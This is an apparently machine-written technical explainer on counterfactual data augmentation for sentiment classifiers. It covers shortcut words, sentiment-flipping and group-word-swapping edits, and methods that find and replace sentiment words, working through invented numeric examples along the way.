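# Counterfactual data augmentation for sentiment classifiers: how the examples are made and what they change

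## How a sentiment classifier learns the wrong words, and how an edited copy corrects it

A sentiment classifier is a model that labels a text as positive or negative. Researchers train it on texts with known labels (for reviews, usually based on the star rating), adjusting the model until its outputs match those labels. But the model can match them partly by relying on words that express no sentiment. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, give an example from reviews of Kindle books. The word "free" appeared often in negative reviews, such as "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", so their classifier associated "free" with negative reviews and mislabeled some positive reviews that contained it.

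Counterfactual data augmentation is meant to fix this by adding edited copies of the training texts, made by a person or a program. The classifier trains on the originals and the copies together. Each copy is a counterfactual example, meaning the text as it would have been if one thing about it had been different and the rest the same. For the sentence above, Wang and Culotta's copy replaces "boring" with "interesting", keeps the word "free", and changes the label from "negative" to "positive".

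### Fine-tuning on labelled reviews

Much of the research on this method uses BERT-style models (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ModernBERT), which are pretrained text encoders that a researcher trains further on labelled examples. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two training stages. The first, pretraining, uses no sentiment labels. The text comes from books and English Wikipedia and totals about 3.3 billion words. The training program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and hides most of the ones it picked. The model learns to predict the original tokens from the text on both sides.

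In the second stage, fine-tuning, the program puts a special marker in front of each review, and the model computes a list of numbers for every token, including the marker. The marker's list (768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT) represents the whole review. A new output layer multiplies this list by a small table of weights, one row per label, and converts the results into probabilities that add up to one. With two labels, this layer has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, compared with 110 million in the pretrained model. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in both. Devlin and colleagues processed 32 texts at a time and made three passes over the data. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) still describes the same method, usually with a small output layer as the only addition.

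The training program adjusts each weight in whichever direction lowers a loss, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The calculation uses only the labels, not the reason a reviewer disliked the book.

The effect is easiest to see in logistic regression, the simpler model that Wang and Culotta use for most of their experiments. The model gives each word one weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and converts the sum $s$ into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ that the review is positive. Suppose all weights start at zero, so that $p$ is 0.5 for every review. The first push on a word's weight is then the average true label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) of the reviews that contain the word, minus 0.5. If 80 of the 100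 reviews with "free" are negative, the push is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The same rule applies to "boring" and every other word.

In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) used a toy linear model to work out when a word like "boring" accounts for the labels so well that "free" adds nothing. A hidden common cause influences two features, $x_1$, which determines the label (up to some random noise), and $x_2$, which has no effect on it. With an exact measurement of $x_1$, linear regression gives $x_2$ a weight of zero. With a noisy measurement, $x_2$ gets a non-zero weight, because it carries information about the common cause and therefore about the part of $x_1$ that the noise obscures. If the measurement noise has variance $v$ and every other constant in their formula is set to 1, the weight on $x_2$ is $v/(3+2v)$, which is zero at $v=0$,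 0.2 at $v=1$, and close to 0.5 when $v$ is very large.

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that a network trained on a limited number of reviews represents sentiment imperfectly, which has an effect similar to noise, although the review text isn't literally noisy. They call the analysis speculative, and it is an analogy, but it explains why a classifier that has learned "boring" might also keep using "free".

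Pretraining on a lot of text seems to reduce the problem without removing it, and larger models have it too. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, a language model with about 70 times as many parameters as the smaller BERT, on reviews they had filtered so that every review mentioning ambiance had a sentiment score of 3 or 4 and every other review had 0, 1 or 2. On test reviews with the opposite pattern, the model was less accurate than one trained without it. (They had added tags to the texts that made the cue easier to pick up, so this is a generous test of whether a large model *can* learn a shortcut, and says little about how often it happens in ordinary data.)

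### Which words count as shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make the text positive or negative. Most papers use the term "spurious feature" or "spurious correlation", for which *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) lists several conflicting definitions. The most useful definition for making edited copies comes from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*: a feature is spuriously correlated with a label if changing the feature would not change which label applies. In the Kindle review, "free" is a shortcut because the review is still negative when "free" is replaced with "long". Replacing "boring" with "interesting" does change the label, so "boring" is a sentiment-carrying word, meaning a word whose replacement can change the correct label.

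By this standard, ordinary classifiers learn many shortcuts. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained linear models on film reviews, and the models gave high positive weights to "romantic", "will", "my" and "has", and high negative weights to "horror", "script" and "minutes".

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses sentences like "the pizza was amazing" to show that the words that predict a label are not always the words that change it. If the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label, but swapping "pizza" for "movie" usually leaves the label unchanged, while swapping "amazing" for "greasy" reverses it. Now suppose negated and plain phrases are equally common in positive and negative reviews. Then "wasn't" predicts nothing on its own, but changing "was" to "wasn't" still reverses the label. Correlation with the label therefore can't identify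 which words are shortcuts, and someone has to use knowledge of the task to sort them.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a stricter view in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, even for "amazing", because a competent reader knows that the word can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence. This is reasonable if the aim is to test whether a machine understands how sentences express sentiment. They grant that using "amazing" helps if the aim is to classify film reviews accurately. The causal sense of "spurious" suits counterfactual data augmentation better, because an editor needs to know which words to change and which to leave, and the strict view doesn't separate them.

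*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways shortcuts get into the data. One is a common cause that affects both the wording and the rating. Fans of romantic comedies may rate all films more generously than horror fans do, so words about romance end up in positive reviews. The other is selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, horror will be linked with high ratings in the dataset even if it isn't among films in general. Veitch and colleagues add that whether a link is objectionable depends on the application, since someone might have good reason to let genre inform a predicted rating.

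Collecting more reviews from the same source doesn't remove the imbalance. Gardner and colleagues model a biased collection process in which a word starts out equally common under both labels, and the collector discards a fraction $r$ of the texts that pair it with one label. Of the remaining texts that contain the word, a share $1/(2-r)$ have the other label. If the collector discards three quarters, that share is 80%, as in the "free" example above. A larger sample only makes the share vary less around 80%.

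### Edits that reverse the sentiment

A sentiment-flipping edit reverses a text's correct label and leaves the rest of the text alone, so the unchanged words appear once with each label. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues give the example of "horror". Each revised horror review keeps the word but has the opposite label, so the word does not predict sentiment across the pair.

The counts below are invented. "Free" occurs in 80 negative and 20 positive book reviews, and every edit keeps the word.

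| Training data | Negative reviews with "free" | Positive reviews with "free" | Share negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originals only | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Originals, plus flipped copies of half of each class | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Originals, plus flipped copies of all 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

In the middle row, flipping half the reviews in each class adds 40 positive copies and 10 negative ones. In the last row, flipping all of them adds 80 positive copies and 20 negative ones. Across the three rows, the first push on the weight of "free" in logistic regression shrinks from −0.3 to −0.1 to zero. Adding flipped copies of a fraction $q$ of each class multiplies the distance from an even split by $(1-q)/(1+q)$. Flipping half therefore removes two thirds of the imbalance, so a program that can edit only some of the reviews can still remove much of it.

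Flipping both classes matters. If only the 80 negative reviews had flipped copies, "free" would occur in 80 negative and 100 positive reviews, making it slightly more common in positive reviews.

The copies also need the originals beside them. By themselves, the 100 flipped copies contain "free" in 20 negative and 80 positive reviews, which is the old shortcut with its sign reversed. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton saw this in practice: linear models trained only on revised reviews still gave high weights to irrelevant words. Gardner and colleagues ask for edited texts that are balanced without the originals, and derive that the edits should then change the label about half the time. In the invented example, such edits would leave "free" in 50 negative and 50 positive copies. But adding those copies to the originals gives 130 and 70, much worse than the 100 and 100 from flipping everything. So the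 half-and-half rule suits a set of edited texts that will stand alone, and anyone who trains on originals and copies together should flip as many as possible. (The derivation also assumes that edits to different words are independent, which Gardner and colleagues consider unrealistic for human editing.)

Edited copies can also teach a classifier to rely less on words that do express sentiment, a problem that *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls myopia. A review often expresses its sentiment in several places, and an edit may change only some of them. Suppose an edit changes "boring" to "interesting" but leaves in the reviewer's complaint about skimming the last chapters. The complaint is evidence of a negative opinion, but it now appears under both labels, so training reduces the weight the classifier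 gives it, just as it does for "free".

Fan and colleagues work this out for a linear classifier. Let $e$ be the size of the weights on the sentiment features that the edits change, $u$ the size of those on the sentiment features they miss, and $r$ the size of those on shortcuts. An ideal classifier uses the first two groups. One trained on the originals uses all three, and one trained on the flipped pairs uses only the first. The cosine similarity to the ideal (1 means the same direction) is

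$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2/(e^2+u^2)}} \text{ for the originals, and } \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+u^2/e^2}} \text{ for the pairs.}$$

With invented sizes $e=2$, $u=1$, $r=2$, the pairs score higher, 0.89 to 0.75. With $e=1$, $u=2$, $r=1$, they score much lower, 0.45 to 0.91. So whether flipping helps depends on how much of the sentiment the edits change and how strong the shortcuts were to begin with. Fan and colleagues expect sentiment classification to be one of the easier cases, since relatively few features of a review determine its label.

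### Edits that keep the sentiment

A sentiment-preserving edit is a change that should leave the correct label as it was. The main use is swapping group words, which identify people by gender, race, age, religion or a similar attribute, names included. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, defined counterfactual data augmentation in this form. For each training text $x$ with label $y$, the method adds a copy $c(x)$ with the same label, where $c$ replaces each gendered word with its partner, such as "actor" for "actress". *It's All in the Name* (2019) illustrates the swap with "the woman cleaned the kitchen", whose copy has "man" in place of "woman". (Lu and colleagues worked on language modelling and on deciding which words refer to the same person. They found that gender bias grew during ordinary training as the loss fell, and that the copies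 counteracted this.)

In another invented example, "actress" occurs in 30 positive and 70 negative film reviews, "actor" occurs in 60 positive and 40 negative ones, and no review contains both words.

| Training data | "Actress": positive / negative | "Actor": positive / negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Originals only | 30 / 70 | 60 / 40 |
| Swapped copies only | 60 / 40 | 30 / 70 |
| Originals and copies | 90 / 110 | 90 / 110 |

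After the swap, both words have 90 positive and 110 negative reviews. The split isn't even, but it is the same for both words, so the choice between "actress" and "actor" no longer predicts whether a review is positive. In logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights, the two words get exactly the same weight, provided every text has its swapped copy. There is no such guarantee for a BERT-style model, because the two words start fine-tuning with different representations from pretraining. Training on both versions of each review encourages the model to give them the same prediction, a property that Veitch and colleagues call counterfactual invariance, but the model still has to be tested for it.

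*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) describes a choice between two-sided augmentation, which trains on originals and copies, and one-sided augmentation, which uses only the copies for further training. The middle row of the table is relevant to this choice because, in this example, the copies alone carry the original bias in reverse.

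A swap rebalances only the words on a list someone has written. If all the "free" reviews also got swapped copies, "free" would go from 80 negative and 20 positive to 160 and 40, so the classifier could still use it as a shortcut. A sentiment-flipping edit rebalances every word it leaves in place, including words nobody suspected. Flipping all the "actress" reviews would give 100 positive and 100 negative. But a flip requires finding and reversing everything that makes a review positive or negative, whereas a program can swap "actress" for "actor" with a dictionary and some grammar rules.

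### The reviews used for training and testing

Most experiments on these edits draw on the same few collections of text:

- IMDb is a set of 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing, from which Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton took a balanced sample of 2,500 for editing.
- The revised test set consists of 488 IMDb test reviews from that sample, which crowd workers edited to reverse their sentiment.
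- SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, about 67,000 of them for training, and some are tricky, like the one about a film that "jumps through the expected hoops with style and even some depth".
- The Amazon test uses product reviews from six categories: beauty, fashion, appliances, gift cards, magazines and software.
- The Yelp test uses customers' reviews of restaurants and other businesses, which Yelp released for a research challenge.
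- The Twitter test uses labelled tweets from SemEval 2017, a research competition.

The revised test set is the more direct check for shortcuts, since an edited review keeps its genre words but takes the opposite label. The Amazon, Yelp and Twitter collections serve as out-of-domain tests, which use texts from a different source than the training data. SST-2 is also out-of-domain when the training data come from IMDb. These tests are a weaker check for shortcuts because a shortcut may still work in the new domain. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues note that a link between genre and sentiment in book reviews would probably fail for kitchen appliances but might well hold for audiobooks, where a classifier that relied on it would lose no accuracy. They also rebalanced the out-of-domain sets to equal numbers of positive and negative texts, which Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had not done, so out-of-domain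 accuracies from the two papers are not directly comparable.

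## Finding and replacing the words that carry the sentiment

To reverse a review's sentiment, a program first has to find the words that express it. The classifier's weights are an unreliable guide, because a large weight can belong to a word that expresses sentiment, such as "boring", or to a shortcut, a word that only correlates with sentiment, such as "free". *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists counts from an earlier project in which Wang and Culotta sorted heavily weighted words by hand. In sentences from film reviews, 174 of these words affected the sentiment and 90 were shortcuts. In Kindle reviews, 100 affected the sentiment and 119 were shortcuts. A program that reversed every heavily weighted word would therefore often change words it should leave alone.

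So a program needs further evidence about each word. Researchers have taken it from near-identical sentences with opposite labels, sentiment dictionaries, and comparisons between several classifiers.

### Matching sentences and looking up antonyms

Wang and Culotta use the following procedure:

1. Train a logistic regression classifier on the original texts and collect the words with large coefficients (weights), positive or negative. The cutoff is 1.0 for single sentences and 0.4 for whole IMDb reviews, which gives around 200 words per dataset.
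2. Take a text that contains one of these words, say "boring", and remove the word. Then search the texts with the opposite label for the one whose wording is most similar once a different word from the list has been taken out of it. The similarity score compares the numbers that BERT computes for the two contexts in its last four layers.
3. Do this for every text that contains "boring" and keep the single best match. If its similarity is above 0.95, "boring" counts as a sentiment-carrying word.
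4. Look up antonyms for the word in an online dictionary and keep those whose coefficient has the opposite sign. If there are none, try the antonyms of its synonyms.
5. In each training text, replace every sentiment-carrying word with an antonym (a random one if there are several) and reverse the label. Texts without such a word get no copy.

The matching in steps 2 and 3 is a substitute for an experiment. "This was an amazing book" matches "This was a boring book" with a similarity of 0.977. The rest of the sentence is the same, so the difference in label presumably comes from "amazing" and "boring".

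But a match can't show which of the two words is responsible for the difference in labels. Suppose the Kindle data contain "This was a free book" with a negative label and "This was a great book" with a positive one. The contexts are identical, so "free" would pass the test, although only "great" expresses sentiment. In most cases this probably doesn't happen, because a negative sentence with "free" also contains a word like "boring", which stays in the context and makes a close positive match harder to find. The similarity score is also fairly loose. "It was a boring read" matched "The book was great and long" at 0.998, higher than the score for the almost identical pair above.

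Despite this, most of the words that pass do carry sentiment. Two student annotators judged 27 of the 32 words on IMDb and 19 of the 23 on Kindle to be sentiment-carrying, a precision of about 84% and 83%. Recall is much lower. Among the heavily weighted words, the students marked 80 as sentiment-carrying on IMDb and 76 on Kindle, and the procedure found about a third and a quarter of these, respectively. It found less than a tenth of the sentiment-carrying words they marked in the full vocabulary (285 and 264). Wang and Culotta accept this trade-off. A word can carry sentiment and still fail the test because a limited training set has no good match for it.

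Low recall is a bigger problem for long reviews than for single sentences, because a long review is more likely to contain complaints that aren't on the list. These stay in the copy and cause the myopia that Fan and colleagues describe.

A person can supply the list instead. Wang and Culotta tried lists of different lengths and found that performance stopped improving after about 100 hand-marked terms. They think the remaining terms add few new copies because they are rare and tend to occur in texts that already contain a listed term. Including them would reverse the existing copies more thoroughly, but apparently that helped little in these tests. Marking 100 words is far less work than rewriting the 1,707 IMDb training reviews by hand, and for this method it looks like a better use of time than improving the automatic search.

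### Antonyms and negation

In the antonym step, requiring the replacement to have the opposite sign removes a lot of noise from the dictionary, and the results are mostly reasonable: "boring" (−2.592) becomes "interesting" (0.734), "dull" becomes "lively" or "colorful", and "fantastic" becomes "unimpressive" or "inferior". But the check relies on the same classifier that the copies are supposed to correct. In one of the errors Wang and Culotta analyse, the original classifier gave "interesting" a coefficient of −0.874. With that classifier, the check would reject "interesting" as a replacement for "boring".

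A dictionary also lists a word's antonyms without regard to the sentence the word appears in. *Reinforced Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Dual Sentiment Classification* (Chen, Xia and Yu, 2021) takes several antonyms per word from WordNet, a large database of word meanings, and generates 32 candidate copies of each sentence. "A good and funny story" can become "a bad and dull tale" or "a stale and boring narration". Some results are odder, such as "a trashy, exploitative, thoroughly unpleasant experience" becoming "a valuable, generative, thoroughly pleasant inexperience".

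Chen and colleagues choose among the candidates by rewarding the generator when a classifier trained on the originals gives the candidate's old label a low probability. Later in training, the reward shifts to a second classifier, trained on the copies. The first reward favors candidates that change the original classifier's prediction, even if the change depends on shortcuts the classifier has learned. The program also replaces nouns with synonyms, such as "story" with "tale". This makes the copies more varied, but if "story" is a shortcut, a copy that uses "tale" instead doesn't help balance how often "story" appears with each label.

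Negation needs its own rule, and Wang and Culotta don't give one. Sometimes swapping the sentiment word is enough, since changing "not good" to "not bad" roughly reverses the sentiment. But "I don't like it" becomes "I don't dislike it", which is faint praise at best. If "like" isn't on the list, the phrase stays negative in a copy labeled positive.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2013) describe an antonym method that handles negation in *Dual Training and Dual Prediction for Polarity Classification*. Their program deletes each negation, leaves the words it applied to unchanged, and replaces sentiment words elsewhere with their antonyms. For example, "I don't like this book. It is boring." becomes "I like this book. It is interesting."

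This also helps the classifier learn the sentiment of "like". When "like" appears in a negative review, a model that only counts words treats it as evidence of a negative opinion. The copy removes "don't", so the same word also appears in a positive review. The rule depends on correctly finding where the negated phrase ends, which is easy in "I don't like this book" and harder in a long sentence with several clauses.

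### Masking words and generating replacements

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Automatically Generated Counterfactuals for Sentiment Analysis*, built a procedure for BERT-style models, which have no single weight per word to look up. They measure a word's importance by hiding it and recording how far the prediction moves. For a word or phrase $p$ in a text $s$, the importance is

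$$\phi(p,s)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}_\beta}\left[\frac{l(s_{-\beta};\hat{s}_\beta)-l(s_{-\beta}\setminus p;\hat{s}_\beta)}{l(s_{-\beta};\hat{s}_\beta)}\right].$$

Here $l$ is the classifier's score, $\beta$ is the context around the phrase, $\hat{s}_\beta$ is a sampled replacement for that context, and $\setminus p$ means that the phrase is masked. The formula gives the average proportional drop in the score when the phrase is masked. Averaging over sampled contexts makes the result depend less on the particular neighboring words. If masking "best" lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3 in one sampled context, that context contributes (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or about 0.67.

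The program first checks each word against an opinion lexicon, a published list of positive and negative words, and keeps only those whose polarity matches the review's label (negative words in a negative review, for example). It then ranks the remaining words by importance score. The lexicon check is an advantage over relying on the classifier alone, because it excludes words such as a director's name, however much the classifier uses them.

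Yang and colleagues then edit the review in two ways:

- **Deletion** removes the most important of the selected words from each sentence.
- **Replacement** goes through the selected words in order of importance. For each one, a masked language model (a model that proposes words for a blank from the words around it) produces 100 candidates. The program keeps those that the lexicon lists with the opposite polarity, and uses the one with the highest importance for the classifier.

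Replacement handles words that have no good antonym in the dictionary. In the paper's examples, "overacted" becomes "lifelike", and "It is badly directed, badly acted and boring" becomes "It is well directed, well acted and entertaining". The program probably needs a large pool of candidates, because a language model will mostly produce negative words after "badly directed, badly acted and", and a positive one may be far down the list.

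Deletion is harder to justify as a way to reverse sentiment. If a program deletes "boring" from "the plot is boring", what remains is neither positive nor a complete sentence. Deletion works when the deleted word is a negation, which is the kind of deletion Yang and colleagues show. They change "No laughs throughout the movie" to "Laughs throughout the movie". They also treat a phrase that starts with a negation, such as "not satisfy you", as one unit when they measure importance.

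Context matters even here. In another of their examples, the reviewer writes that the film is one of those that "should not be remade" but is in itself "not a bad film". Their program deletes both negations, so in the copy the film should be remade and is a bad film. The second change makes the review harsher, and it isn't clear that a reader would call the copy the opposite of the original.

If the replacements don't change the classifier's prediction, the program goes on substituting similar words until the prediction flips. Yang and colleagues give the example "The film is pretty bad, and her performance is overacted", which becomes "The film is pretty good, and her performance is lifelike". The new sentence is clearly positive, but the classifier still labels it negative. The program then uses the importance score to select "her" and replaces it with "their".

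This step seems to work against the purpose of the copies. The version with "her" is a positive review that the classifier mislabels because of a shortcut, so it is the most useful training example available. Changing "her" to "their" produces a copy the classifier already labels correctly, and removes "her" from the positive text, where it would have offset the "her" in the negative original.

Yang and colleagues list these further edits as a separate group of training examples, alongside the deletions and replacements, so the training data may also include some of the versions with "her". But the full training set has about 3,400 reviews, twice the number of originals, which leaves an average of one edited version per original after a filter discards those that differ too much from their originals. Many reviews must therefore have contributed only one version, and it would be better to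 use the one from before the further edit.

The procedure assumes that reviews express sentiment through words in the lexicon, but sarcastic reviews often don't. Yang and colleagues report that their program struggles with "Watch this only if someone has a gun to your head ... maybe." The sentence is clearly negative but has no obvious negative word to replace. Antonym methods have the same problem, so both approaches will tend to make copies of reviews with explicit sentiment words.

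Each copy is also specific to one classifier, because the importance scores come from the model that will later be trained on the copies. Making one copy of an IMDb review took about 3.4 seconds with RoBERTa-Large, so repeating this for each new model is practical for a few thousand reviews but slow for a few million.

### Letting several classifiers vote

Jin, Choi and colleagues (*COBA*, 2025) tried to avoid this dependence on one model by fine-tuning four models on the same data. They then used three standard methods to extract the five most important words in each text for each model. LIME hides random words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes from blank to the real text. Shapley values average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words.

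The four models agreed surprisingly little on the top words. On IMDb, the share common to all four was between 7.0% and 8.6%, depending on the method. On the shorter SST-2 sentences, it was between 14% and 27%. The overlap between at least two models was much higher, at 75% to 85%.

Many of the top words weren't the kind that usually expresses an opinion. On SST-2, only 16% to 35% of them were adjectives and adverbs, while 35% to 68% were nouns. For BERT-base on IMDb, about half weren't nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs, but belonged to a group that includes determiners, numerals and words like "who" and "where".

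One example is a positive review by someone who "really enjoyed" a Nancy Drew film and found it entertaining. The most important word for BERT-base was "Nancy", so a program that used BERT-base alone to decide what to reverse would start with that name. RoBERTa-base put weight on "succeeded", which Jin and colleagues think matters little in that sentence.

CoBA, the method Jin and colleagues propose, therefore combines votes from five classifiers (BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-large, DistilBERT and BART-base). Each classifier votes for its five most important words in a review. Words with enough votes count as sentiment-carrying, and the other words that received a vote count as shortcuts. The user can also add known shortcuts by hand. A language model then rewrites the parts of the review that contain sentiment-carrying words and keeps the parts that contain shortcuts.

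The number of votes a word needs is slightly unclear. The written rule requires more than $(n+1)/2$ votes from $n$ classifiers, which means four out of five. But Jin and colleagues describe the rule as majority voting, and they also test it with a single classifier, where the rule would require more than one vote, which is impossible. So they probably used three out of five.

Voting removes the quirks of individual models. It can't remove a shortcut that all the models have learned. Suppose each of the five classifiers independently has the same chance of picking a certain word:

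| Chance that each classifier picks the word | At least three votes | At least four votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 16% | 3% |
| 80% | 94% | 74% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% |

A word like "Nancy", which perhaps one model in three relies on, will usually be classed as a shortcut. But the vote can't distinguish a word that 90% of models rely on because it expresses an opinion from one that 90% rely on because it is common in negative reviews. If most of the horror reviews in the training data are negative, all five classifiers may learn to rely on "horror". CoBA would then class "horror" as sentiment-carrying, and the language model might rewrite a phrase that should stay the same in the copy. The strongest shortcuts in a dataset are the most likely to be misclassified like this, and they also most need correcting. Using more classifiers doesn't help, because they all train on the same reviews.

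The opposite error is also likely, especially in long reviews. A review may contain 20 words that express an opinion, but each classifier contributes only five, so many real sentiment words will get one or two votes. CoBA will then class them as shortcuts and protect them. The low agreement on IMDb suggests that this happens often.

Jin and colleagues mention a different limitation, that a vote may overrule one model that is more robust than the others. They also tested different numbers of voters. After training on the copies, BERT's accuracy on IMDb was 93.5% with one voter, 93.1% with three, 95.4% with five and 94.1% with seven. Five was best, but three should have done better than one if voting were responsible for most of the gain.

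They also had a language model pick out the two kinds of words directly, without any vote. BERT's IMDb accuracy was then 94.4%, a point lower than with the vote, and ModernBERT's was 96.9% with either method. A language model is trained on far more text than one set of reviews, so it should be less likely to treat "horror" as an insult. Since the difference in accuracy is small, the language model looks like the safer choice when the training data have a strong shortcut.

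### One review, four sets of rules

The copies below start from an invented negative review: "I don't like this book. It was free, and her plot is boring." In this hypothetical case, "boring" is on Wang and Culotta's list of sentiment-carrying words and "like" isn't, and in CoBA "boring" gets five votes, "free" four and "like" two. Each copy gets a positive label.

| Method | Words it selects | Resulting copy |
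| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and Culotta | "boring" | I don't like this book. It was free, and her plot is interesting. |
| Xia and colleagues | "don't" to delete, "boring" to reverse | I like this book. It was free, and her plot is interesting. |
| Yang and colleagues, replacement only | "boring" | I don't like this book. It was free, and her plot is entertaining. |
| Yang and colleagues, with the negation deleted and the extra step | "don't", "boring", then "her" | I like this book. It was free, and their plot is entertaining. |
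| CoBA | "boring" and "free" to change, "like" to keep | I don't like this book. It was worth every penny, and her plot is gripping. |

Only the copy made with Xia and colleagues' rule is positive throughout and keeps both "free" and "her". Wang and Culotta's copy also keeps both words, but it still says "I don't like this book". Yang and colleagues' replacement step leaves that sentence negative too, though for a different reason. In a negative review it looks only for negative words, and "like" is positive, so the sentence becomes positive only if the program also deletes the negation. With that deletion and the extra step, the copy reads well but loses "her". CoBA's copy contradicts itself and drops "free", the shortcut it was supposed to preserve.

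The example is harder than average because it has a negation and two possible shortcuts in 13 words. For "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", Wang and Culotta's list and Yang and colleagues' replacement step would both produce a good copy. CoBA would too, as long as "free" didn't get enough votes. But negation is common in reviews, and a simple rule from 2013 handles it better here than some of the newer methods.

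### Necessary words and sufficient words

One common way to recognize a sentiment-carrying word is to estimate its average effect, meaning how much more often a sentence is positive with the word than a similar sentence without it. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, point out that this underrates a word when others in the sentence express the same sentiment. In "This movie is excellent and marvelous", removing "excellent" hardly changes the sentiment, because "marvelous" is still there.

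They measured this on Kindle reviews. A positive word had an average effect of 0.547 when the rest of the sentence had equal numbers of positive and negative words, and 0.239 when the rest had three more positive words than negative ones. The effect of negative words shrank similarly, from −0.493 to −0.207. A fixed cutoff could therefore class a real sentiment word as a shortcut just because reviewers tend to use it in enthusiastic sentences.

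Cheng and colleagues replace the average effect with two probabilities from the theory of causation. For a positive word, the probability of necessity applies to positive sentences that contain the word, and is the chance that the sentence would not be positive without it. The probability of sufficiency applies to negative sentences that lack the word, and is the chance that adding it would make the sentence positive. Let $p_1$ be the probability of a positive label with the word and $p_0$ the probability without it, with the rest of the sentence held fixed. Their formulas then simplify to

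$$\text{necessity}=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}, \qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

Both are the effect $p_1-p_0$ divided by something that is at most 1. Some invented numbers show what the division achieves:

| Word and context | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | Effect | Necessity | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "excellent", no other sentiment words | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
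| "excellent", next to "marvelous" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| "and", no other sentiment words | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

When "excellent" appears alongside "marvelous", its average effect and its necessity both fall almost to the level of "and". The low necessity is correct, because the sentence would be positive without "excellent". The sufficiency of "excellent" stays far higher, so in this situation sufficiency accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the average effect.

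Cheng and colleagues start with the words most strongly associated with each label and estimate each word's probability of necessity and probability of sufficiency. They average necessity over the sentences with the word's associated label, and sufficiency over the sentences with the other label. They then rank the words by a weighted sum of the two and treat the top $k$ percent as sentiment-carrying. They got the best results with equal weights and $k=20$.

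To check the ranking, they had OpenAI's o1 model label the words and then verified the labels by hand. Their ranking matched these labels better than the rankings from four methods that use average effects, on all three datasets (food reviews, IMDb and SST-2) and with all three pretrained models they tried. On SST-2 with ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, the area under the curve was above 0.8, meaning that a randomly chosen sentiment-carrying word ranked above a randomly chosen shortcut more than 80% of the time.

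Cheng and colleagues use the ranking to train the classifier rather than to edit reviews. They train it to keep its representation of a sentence similar when the shortcuts are missing and to change it when the sentiment-carrying words are missing. The ranking could replace steps 2 and 3 of Wang and Culotta's procedure without other changes, but how well it would work as the first step of an editing program is an open question.

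*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2025) is further from word editing. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Robust Text Classification* (2024), computes necessity and sufficiency for features in the model's last layer, then retrains that layer to rely on the features that score well. These features are numbers inside the network, so the method doesn't give an editor a list of words to replace.

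Negation also causes problems for these estimates. The formulas assume that a given word, whenever it affects the label, pushes it in the same direction. In "This film is not excellent", the word "excellent" makes a positive label less likely, so $p_1$ is smaller than $p_0$ and both formulas give a negative number, which can't be a probability. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that "not", "never" and "hardly" break the assumption, and that the data then only give bounds on the two probabilities. They expect this to affect only a few sentences. The estimates may still be good enough for ranking words, since a word's score averages over many sentences, but a program that edits reviews one at a time would need a separate rule for each negated phrase.

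## Rewriting whole reviews with people and language models

People can reverse the sentiment of a review without a word list or a special rule for negation, so Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had crowd workers write the revised IMDb reviews. Researchers still use these revisions as the standard for judging automatic methods. Those methods have moved from filling in blanks to prompting large language models, and the newest produce examples that work nearly as well for training as the crowd workers' edits.

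### What crowd workers change

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton dropped the longest fifth of the reviews to keep the task manageable and sampled 2,500 of the rest. They showed each review to two workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers had to edit the review so that the opposite label applied, keep the text coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes.

Workers spent roughly five minutes on each revision and earned $0.65 for it, or $7.80 an hour. Two revisions of every review cost about $3,250 and took over 400 hours. The researchers inspected the revisions over four weeks and rejected about 2% because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam. They approved no revision for 60 reviews. If rejections were independent, only about one review in 2,500 would have both revisions rejected, so some reviews are probably hard to reverse. For each of the other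 2,440 reviews, the researchers kept one approved revision at random, and used 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for the revised test set.

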